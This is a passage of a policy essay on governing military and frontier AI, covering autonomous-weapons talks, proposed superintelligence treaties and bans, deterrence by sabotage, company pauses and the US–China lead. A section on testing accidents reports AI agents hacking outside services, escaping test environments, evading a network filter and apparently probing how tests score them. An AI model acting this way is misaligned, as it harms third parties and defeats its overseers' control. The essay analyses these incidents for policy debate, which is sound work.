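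An earlier draft from the expert group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), illustrates how the two tiers would work. It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects its users could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the types of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of attacks. It also called for a way to switch the weapon off and a safeguard against the weapon significantly changing its own mission. Under that draft, the twenty-minute flight over the desert would fall in the regulated tier, while the day-long flight over a town might well be prohibited. This fits the case for regulating use, since the drone is the same on both flights.

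In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commented on a July draft and asked states to add two limits on autonomous weapons that the draft lacked. The first would restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to carrying passengers before the strike. The bus was a lawful target only while the soldiers were using it, and a drone may not notice the change. The second limit would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk.

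Several provisions disappeared late in the talks. The December draft had told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully. In den Bosch removed this on 3 September because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text also lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

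The loss of traceability weakens the argument for regulating use. If armies don't have to keep a record of how a drone chose its target, investigators will often be unable to show that anyone broke a rule on human control.

The text is not currently binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, which also reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations, that each state conducts its own legal reviews, and that nothing in it should restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data. Russia told a later meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. In November the convention's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend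 talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Even if the draft's wording became a treaty, it would leave investigations of unlawful strikes to each state's internal procedures. So the September text is fairly good evidence that rivals can agree on how to describe an autonomous weapon and on some principles for using one, but weak evidence that they will accept a rule that requires them to give something up, because the text no longer includes several rules that might have done so.

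### Harm before anyone uses the model

All of these rules address harm from the use of a finished system, but a model can do damage earlier. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company was still testing them, and the hack did not involve a commander choosing a target or a customer breaking the terms of service. A thief could also steal a model's weights before its release and ignore every rule about its use. If loss of control is the main danger, this is a serious gap.

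The usual reply is that governments can regulate testing and security too. They could require developers to test dangerous abilities on isolated networks, protect model weights from theft, report incidents and let outside experts check the precautions. Biology already has similar rules. A laboratory may study a dangerous virus only with the containment that authorities require, and few people would call that a ban on virology.

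Parts of this approach exist. The EU's AI Act regulates uses, but it also requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The first of the Pentagon's two reviews comes before formal development. Armies can also set conditions when they buy. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a March 2026 briefing by SIPRI on its report about military purchasing. At the purchasing stage, armies specify how people and machines will work together and carry out legal reviews. An army could refuse to buy any drone that its maker hadn't tested where the army expects to fight. Such conditions would do little about a frontier laboratory that has no military contract, or about an accident before the sale.

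Governments have been reluctant to accept international rules of this kind. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports that in January one delegation asked for effective oversight of the development of autonomous weapons and of their supply chains, because design choices can affect whether a weapon can comply with the law. Others complained that the draft only recommended testing, training and legal reviews. By September the draft no longer mentioned design and development. National rules on testing may be easier to pass, but they would apply to a rival's laboratories only if the rival adopted them too.

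The reply is convincing about careless testing and poor security, which better rules could plausibly fix. But it gives up part of the original position, since a government that licenses training and testing no longer leaves development unrestricted. It also assumes that adequate precautions exist. If a regulator decided that no company could safely contain its next model, it would have to refuse permission to train those models, and the licensing rule would act as a halt for as long as the regulator refused.

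## The case that development can be prevented

Some people want governments to refuse that permission deliberately, at least for superintelligence. They argue that a state could endanger itself as much as its enemies by hurrying to build a machine it may not be able to control.

### Why a race could endanger the winner

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, direct this argument at Aschenbrenner and others who wanted the United States to race for superintelligence. They borrow from these opponents the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They don't defend either assumption, but they claim that anyone who believes both should fear the race.

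To be decisive, an AI system would have to let its owner attack a nuclear power without fear of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might do this by revealing where submarines are hiding or pinpointing mobile missile launchers. The gain would also have to be sudden, because otherwise rivals could keep up by building their own systems, or step in before the leader had finished.

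The first danger is war. China and Russia would see an American project of this kind as a threat to their survival, and might attack data centres and chip factories before it succeeded. They could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the racing state to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The state might keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expect to win the race themselves, in which case the race is close and the United States can't count on winning.

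A race to superintelligence also risks loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that a machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. The sudden leap in ability that would make such a machine decisive would also, in theory, make it hardest to control, and a race leaves less time to prepare. Even an obedient superintelligence could endanger the American democracy that the race was meant to protect, because whoever gave it orders would have little need to listen to voters or courts.

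This is a strong reply to someone who says that superintelligence will decide everything and that America must therefore have it first. It matters less to an official who expects AI to improve armies gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence, so their argument gives the Pentagon no reason to close GenAI.mil. The argument also does not show that racing is worse than coming second. A government might accept a serious risk of losing control of its own machine if it thought the alternative was submitting to a rival's. Whether it faces that choice depends on what the rival would do if both could stop.

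Scher and colleagues object to the plan of building useful systems and stopping just short of a dangerous one, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. They add that stopping late would be harder, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control the people who run it as well as the people who might train another. That last point seems right, given how easily model weights spread.

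Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, have signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done "safely and controllably", along with strong public support. The signatures show only that many people want a ban, and the statement does not specify who would enforce it or how.

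### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues proposed an answer a month later in their draft treaty. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that handles daily work. Neither country would be likely to accept less control than this. But the council would also approve inspections of suspected sites, so either country could apparently block inspections of its own sites, and each would have to rely partly on its own intelligence services to monitor the other.

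Every other country would have to comply as well. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped while everyone else continued, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That is a smaller lead than Trump's claim that nobody is in third place suggests, but two years might be enough time for the two governments to put pressure on whoever came third.

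Each member would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the company says it only wanted to build a better chatbot.

The limit on privately held chips helps enforce the cap on training compute. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, and sixteen of these can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, which real training runs don't reach, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years without a break to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. To stop people getting round this by linking several small clusters, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have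 a fast connection or work on the same task.

The limits on research are meant to guard against both gradual and sudden drops in the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that someone will find a quite different approach to AI that needs few chips, in which case the cap would do little.

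The draft's definitions depend on how much compute people use and how many chips they have, with no exception for armed forces. Its examples of clusters that need monitoring include "every supercomputer", which would cover those at military laboratories. Armies could still adapt models they already own, because further training would stay legal up to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Anything above 10²² would need monitoring and approved techniques. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is much stricter on this point. Scher and colleagues also say their definition of AI shouldn't cover obviously safe software, such as image recognition, so it presumably wouldn't cover the model in a tank-hunting drone.

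If a state openly defied the treaty, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and controls on chip exports. They could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the state's AI work if those failed. This wording appears to allow sabotage or force.

The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, Scher and colleagues would want to see, among other things, researchers solve AI control problems for years and agree on which methods work. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, that its inspections could leak secrets, and that it would create surveillance powers that governments might abuse. Because the chips would still exist, a state that left the treaty might be able to train a forbidden model quickly.

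The largest obstacle is that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty, as Scher and colleagues concede. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. Leaders may, but they could also see the power of superintelligence as a reason to hurry, as Aschenbrenner did.

### A ban in American law

Senator Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders's argument is simpler than Katzke and Futerman's and doesn't depend on military advantage. He says that if the heads of the AI companies acknowledge they are losing control of their technology, society shouldn't let them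 make it more powerful.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, unlike the one in the Statement, and would cover acquiring and distributing such systems as well as building them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. After the pause on other advanced AI, companies would have to submit their plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced model and get its final approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

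People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could forfeit their assets or face a "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and stop doing business for good, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

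It is less clear whether the bill would bind the armed forces. It applies to a "person or entity", but American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, so the answer could depend largely on whether "entity" includes it. The penalties also seem designed for companies, since they include cancelling a charter, which could not dissolve the US Army. This might matter less in practice, because the ban would still affect the Pentagon through its suppliers unless the Pentagon trained frontier models itself.

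The list of forbidden "precursor" abilities could cause the Pentagon more immediate trouble. According to Roll Call, it includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and deceiving humans. The American government runs laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and it studies biological weapons to defend against them. If the bill applies to the government and has no exemption for this work, some of that work could not use the best AI. Congress could easily write an exemption, but an army free to build what companies could not would still risk losing control of it.

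Representative Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This is the strongest objection to the bill. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and would make export controls part of the effort. But the domestic pause would begin whether or not other countries agreed. Creating a cabinet department and writing its rules could easily take longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would need to catch up. Someone who fears loss of control more than China might accept that risk. A bill that took effect once China passed a matching law would better suit anyone who wants a halt because a race is bad for security.

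The Los Angeles Times reported that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

### Prevention by threat

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals could prevent a dangerous AI project without signing an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang ran Scale AI, the firm behind Defense Llama, when they published their strategy. They call the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

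If an American company, with government backing, started a project that could give the United States control over every other state, China would have two reasons to stop it. The project might succeed, leaving China at America's mercy, or the company might lose control of its AI, which could harm everyone. Chinese intelligence would first have to detect the project, by using spies or breaking into computers. Ideally, Beijing would already have said which kinds of project it would not tolerate and how it would respond.

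If the project went ahead anyway, China could secretly interfere with the training run to make the model worse. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre, perhaps with missiles. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Each government would know that the other could wreck its bid for dominance, so neither would have much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid mistakes.

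This kind of prevention is much narrower than the treaty, because it would stop a bid for dominance but leave the rest of AI development alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to adopt AI weapons, make more chips at home and keep advanced AI away from terrorists, so someone who believes that armies need AI could agree with nearly all of their proposal.

The main attraction of deterrence is that it doesn't require a rival to sign a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the leading AI powers already deter each other through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because sabotage is relatively easy. But deterrence also requires each government to believe the other's threat. Trump's remarks about winning the race with China don't suggest that he expects China to sabotage the winner, though by winning he may not have meant the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter.

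Unclear red lines are a serious weakness of MAIM. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, it has to act before the dangerous system exists, and a training run for superintelligence may look much like one for a better office assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves treat deciding when to attack as harder than preparing the attack. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success, but defining thresholds and signalling intent as "wicked" problems, which have neither.

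A treaty could help by setting an explicit limit. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may be too low or too high, but both sides would know what it is. Without an agreed limit, each government would have to guess how much AI development the other would tolerate.

The other objection is escalation. Katzke and Futerman describe the same strikes on data centres, but as the way a race leads to war. The attacker hopes the conflict will stay limited, but the victim has nuclear weapons and may not treat it as limited. MAIM works only as long as each side believes the threat and nobody has to carry it out. Secret sabotage might be safer, but it is a poor warning, because engineers whose training run fails may assume the mistake was their own and try again.

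MAIM also does little to prevent accidents in ordinary commercial research. A government watching closely for a rival's bid for dominance might miss a company testing its next product.

### Accidents during testing

The research organisation METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also entered four other online services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and entered the real systems of three organisations. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company after a test setup error gave it internet access.

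In each case the harm came from testing rather than use. The incidents also illustrate, on a small scale, Katzke and Futerman's point about control. If an army had been testing the agents and they had broken into a rival's defence ministry, the rival might well have taken the break-in for a deliberate attack.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. It says it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack between 11 and 13 July. Sanders's office puts the delay at nearly two weeks. If a company can take a week or more to recognise its own agents' work, a foreign intelligence service would have trouble detecting the danger in time to respond with sabotage.

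But the incidents are weak evidence about superintelligence. Sanders's office picked the alarming messages it quotes, such as "We should obey collective", from tens of thousands. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, which is very different from trying to seize power. People also eventually contained the agents. Mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and better procedures might prevent a repeat. Supporters of regulated testing can therefore cite the same evidence. The evidence favours a halt only if one also thinks that containment will fall behind as the models improve.

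### When companies paused

In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their models became too dangerous to operate and safeguards were not in place. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders's office complained on 3 September that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

That was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on hold until 28 August, six days before it released Astra. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

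OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Dario Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. In 2024 he had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase Katzke and Futerman cite as an example of what would alarm China and Russia. Now he wanted outside evaluators to work inside the AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic on the evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

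Anthropic committed to taking only the first of Amodei's three steps alone, and letting evaluators in doesn't by itself slow development. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. So in the essay Amodei is calling for a mutual slowdown that he thinks his company can't bring about alone, which is much less than the ban that Sanders wants.

The pauses do show that companies can stop training quickly, which counts against the idea that nobody can interrupt AI development. They also show that managers will sometimes accept a delay when their own systems frighten them, even with competitors close behind. This is encouraging for a government that wants to impose a halt, because it would be ordering companies to do something they have already done.

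But each company chose what to stop and when to start again. The August pauses lasted weeks and left other work running. The companies paused to fix safeguards so that development could continue, whereas a halt by states would have to bind companies that thought their safeguards were already good enough. It would also have to cover foreign and military laboratories, and neither government would take the other's word that its laboratories had stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the contest between states. The August pauses don't contradict this, since no government joined them.

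Anthropic's change of policy shows how much a voluntary pause depends on competitors. The company had committed to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it revised its safety policy so that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a company might stop if the law stopped its competitors at the same time, and it could support that law without believing that any of them would stop voluntarily.

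## How much national defence depends on the most advanced AI

If governments halted frontier training, armies would keep the models they already have but go without newer ones. How much a halt would weaken defence therefore depends on how much better a new model does a job than an old one. The difference is probably small for a drone but could be very large for an agency that breaks into foreign computers.

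### Drones and target selection

Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that both sides in Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. One reason to build such drones is that an enemy can jam the radio link to a pilot. A drone that has lost its link can't reach a data centre either, so its model has to run on a small onboard chip, and frontier models are far too big for that.

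Frontier models are awkward to use near the front line. According to The Cipher Brief, OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons, sensors or the equipment that troops carry. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is still at an early stage. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the same publication that Ukraine had shown how to use AI in autonomous drones, and that the United States was still learning. The United States already has the best models, so their quality is probably not what is holding it back. Engineers may want a large model to help write a drone's software, but they can use an existing one.

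Target selection is harder to judge, because much of it happens at headquarters, where staff have a network connection and a large model can be useful. An image recogniser can pick out vehicles in satellite pictures, and a language model can compare intelligence reports and draft a list of targets for an officer to check. Perez says armed forces already use AI for intelligence and planning, largely through platforms from companies such as Palantir. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and it signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wants AI to help soldiers decide faster and strike more precisely, according to Smith's *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (2026).

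It is less clear how much worse this work would go with last year's models. A newer model would probably summarise reports more reliably, but it could not correct a target list that analysts had built from out-of-date photographs.

AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes a witness, Mahmood, who testified that in the 2026 fighting Iran had "used weapons systems powered by Chinese AI technology to attack American warfighters". This is one person's claim, and "powered by" could refer to anything from a guidance chip to a language model, so it doesn't settle how much defence depends on the most advanced AI. If the claim is true, a country without a frontier AI company armed itself with imported AI that was probably some way behind the best. That would suggest an army can get considerable use out of AI without the newest model.

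### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, when perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used any AI. The platform passed one million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By July it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September it had two million weekly users (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), roughly two-thirds of the three million or so staff with access.

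Much of the Pentagon's use of its AI platform is for paperwork. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, PowerPoint slides and award packages, and in June officials boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The Pentagon is also testing agents that fill in the compliance documents it requires before anyone can run new software. This may save many hours, but some service members told reporters that the platform resembled a commercial product more than a "military force multiplier", and others worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive data.

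Today's models can write a memo, so a halt would do little harm to this work, though it would delay better models that might invent fewer facts. The Pentagon says the platform can also analyse drone footage, which is closer to combat, but a halt would still leave the department with the tools it has now.

### Finding flaws in software

Cyber operations make it much harder to argue for a halt. Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider break in. A model that reads code well can find such a mistake and write either an attack or a repair. The newest model may be able to do this in cases where older ones can't. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

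The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American military networks, has kept testing Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting, says the agency is using it experimentally for both defence and attack. The NSA uses Mythos to look for holes in American military networks, and its officials say that finding and fixing them would be much harder without it. The agency also uses it to search for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Tests of whether Mythos could get into the best-protected foreign networks were still under way, so the people using it did not yet know how useful it would be against them.

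A senior official who had recently left the government compared stopping Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament". The phrase fits better here than in Stanley's comment about a slowdown, because this official was talking about taking away a tool the NSA already has. The NSA would keep that tool under a cap on new training but lose it under a ban on possessing models that can hack computers. The Sanders–Casar bill may contain such a ban, if Reason's reading is right.

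A cap would deny the NSA a successor to Mythos, and there is a serious argument that defenders need each new model before attackers get it. An attacker needs only one security hole, while a defender has to find all the serious ones, write repairs and persuade the owners of power stations and hospitals to install them, which can take months. If both sides get an equally good model on the same day, the attacker can start at once, while the defender is still making repairs. A head start lets defenders search their own software first. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Mythos within months, so on this argument the American lead gives defenders roughly that long to make repairs.

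Cyberattacks are already a threat without better AI. Chinese hackers have entered American communications and infrastructure networks in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says that the basic threats existed before AI made headlines, and that AI could greatly increase their speed and scale.

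Supporters of a mutual halt can reply that it would hold back new attack tools as well. Defenders could use the halt to repair the flaws that today's models find, and the same model would probably find fewer new flaws each time it searched the same code. That should help defenders over the years, as long as people install the repairs.

The reply has limits, though, because a halt wouldn't remove attack tools already in use. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so criminals and spies would keep whatever those companies had published before the halt. Attackers could also get more out of an old model by giving it better software tools or more time. Defenders could do the same, so both attack and defence could keep improving during a halt.

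A unilateral halt is much more dangerous in this field, because rivals would go on improving their attack tools. More computing power might make up for part of the loss. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, enough to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker. But this comparison assumes that American and Chinese models are of roughly equal quality. If a halt left American models behind, running more copies might not help, because they may all miss a flaw that a better model would find.

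### How far ahead the United States is

How much a country would lose by stopping alone also depends on how soon a rival would catch up. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes the research group Epoch AI's average of seven months and adds about two, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The lowest estimate, two to three months, comes from an opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. Perez warns that China also runs models it hasn't made public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than these estimates.

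The gap is much wider in computing power. Hindustan Times reports that American experts think China is several years behind in producing the most advanced chips. Estimates of the American advantage in AI compute range from about seven to one (The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*) to sixteen to one (80,000 Hours). The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things, since ChinaTalk's figure of sixteen compares only the leading companies.

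The United States has a large advantage in chips but a lead of only half a year or so in AI. ChinaTalk attributes this to Chinese companies learning from American ones. One method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Companies that are behind can also copy published methods, buy training data after the price has fallen, or steal secrets. The think tank IFP estimates that the difference in compute alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

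An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. If the US government limited the compute that companies put into research, or their use of AI to automate it, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. If companies waited longer to release finished models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the true gap might not shrink at all.

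Neither version is a halt. If the United States stopped alone, China could keep copying American work until it caught up, which is consistent with the six months that Scher and colleagues allowed for catching up. After that, China would have nobody to copy and far fewer chips than the United States. Overtaking would therefore take longer than catching up, perhaps much longer if export controls on chips held. But a unilateral halt of many years would give China time to catch up and overtake.

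Parrack is more optimistic because he considers a milder measure, "pacing", in which companies run frontier research below its maximum speed but keep deploying the models they have. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal levels of AI. It could then give up some speed to spend time on safety and security without falling behind. He also points out that American companies aren't on course to protect their models from a hostile government's spies, who could erase much of the lead by stealing them. Time spent on security might therefore protect more of the lead than the slower research would lose.

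### What a few months are worth to an army

Armed forces are slow to make use of a new model. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because turning AI into a battlefield advantage takes years. Staff need training, clean data, secure computers and clear lines of authority. Much of the equipment is also older than the software they want to connect to it.

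The military can be slow to adopt AI even when it needs no new weapons, as with GenAI.mil. The Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported the rollout on 1 September. Millions of civilians were already using the chatbot, yet the wait of nearly seven months was about as long as the whole American lead in AI.

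Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, worries that the United States could have the most advanced AI and still lose a war. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* compares this to inventing the tank and then failing to adopt it properly. The Pentagon evidently sees the problem. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it demands systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). If it can update its systems that quickly, a short lead in AI will be worth more than it is today. Such a lead may already be worth a lot in cyber operations, since the NSA can try a new model on a network without first building it into a vehicle.

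Slow adoption gives some officials another reason to oppose a halt. If America leads in building the best models and China is better at putting ordinary models to use, a halt to frontier development would stop America from extending its lead but not China from extending its own. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, agrees that the country with the most advanced models won't necessarily gain the largest military advantage. But the officials' argument is a better case for faster adoption than for training bigger models, and it assumes that China is as good at adoption as its plans suggest. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements.

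In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up safety rules. He calls the opposite view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it rests on three false promises: that speed produces a durable lead, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that deregulation makes the country safer. Against the promise of a durable lead, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He rejects the promise of safety because he expects unregulated AI to spread tools for information warfare and biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

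Abiri is probably right that any single advance spreads quickly. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, DeepSeek took only four months to release a comparable one. But the overall American lead has lasted better than his figures suggest. Models with similar scores can still be many months apart, and Chinese models were still about half a year behind in late 2026 because American companies had kept improving theirs. Always being half a year ahead may not matter much to an army that takes years to adopt new technology, but it could matter a great deal to the NSA.

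His argument also supports regulation more clearly than it supports a halt. He claims that good rules can help companies innovate, which may be true of a testing requirement but can't be of an order to stop. An advocate of a halt can still use his point that a brief American pause gives up less than talk of a race suggests.

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, published on 6 October, thinks that people who expect a slower America to hand China victory have misread what Beijing is capable of. The title refers to a famous mistake. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, and Washington hurried to build its own. The forecast was badly wrong. (Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy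 article, gives these figures and makes the same comparison with AI.)

The comparison is useful up to a point. The Air Force worked from estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, and people make similar guesses about China today. Qian's examples include electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity doesn't make up for missing chips. Some Chinese-born researchers return home, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough for them, better figures about China won't change their minds.

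But Soviet missiles were secret, while anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. Estimates of America's present lead therefore involve much less guesswork than estimates of the Soviet arsenal did, even allowing for models that China keeps to itself. People still have to guess how fast China would move if America slowed down, and the missile gap doesn't help them do that. It shows that fear can make people overestimate a rival's strength, but not that it has done so this time.

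All these reassurances assume that a country that is behind can eventually catch up. Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, thinks this may stop being true. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), he argues that better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind might improve its weaker models too slowly ever to close the gap. With missiles, the side that was behind could build more. Brose has a commercial interest in the matter because his company sells autonomous and AI-driven weapons, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

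If AI made a company's research four times as fast, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as two years did before. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* suggests that even a lead that stays the same length could become more dangerous, because a model's absolute capabilities matter as well as how far behind it is.

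Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last, because the follower's research would also speed up once its own models were good enough. The leader could stay out of reach only if each improvement made the next one easier, more or less without end, and most technologies run into diminishing returns. Arbel and Tokson also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the improvements.

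That is a reasonable expectation, but nobody has watched this process run its course, and the stakes are high if it is wrong. The argument that no lead lasts also has a gap. Chinese companies learn mostly from models that American companies release. If a company didn't release its best model and used it only to design the next one, outsiders would have nothing to distil and would have to steal the model or its secrets instead. A lead of a few months could then matter enormously, and a country that had stopped development on its own might regret it.

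Brose's point applies to falling behind, though, so it is an objection to stopping alone and not to a halt that both countries observe.

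## Whether rival states would gain by stopping together

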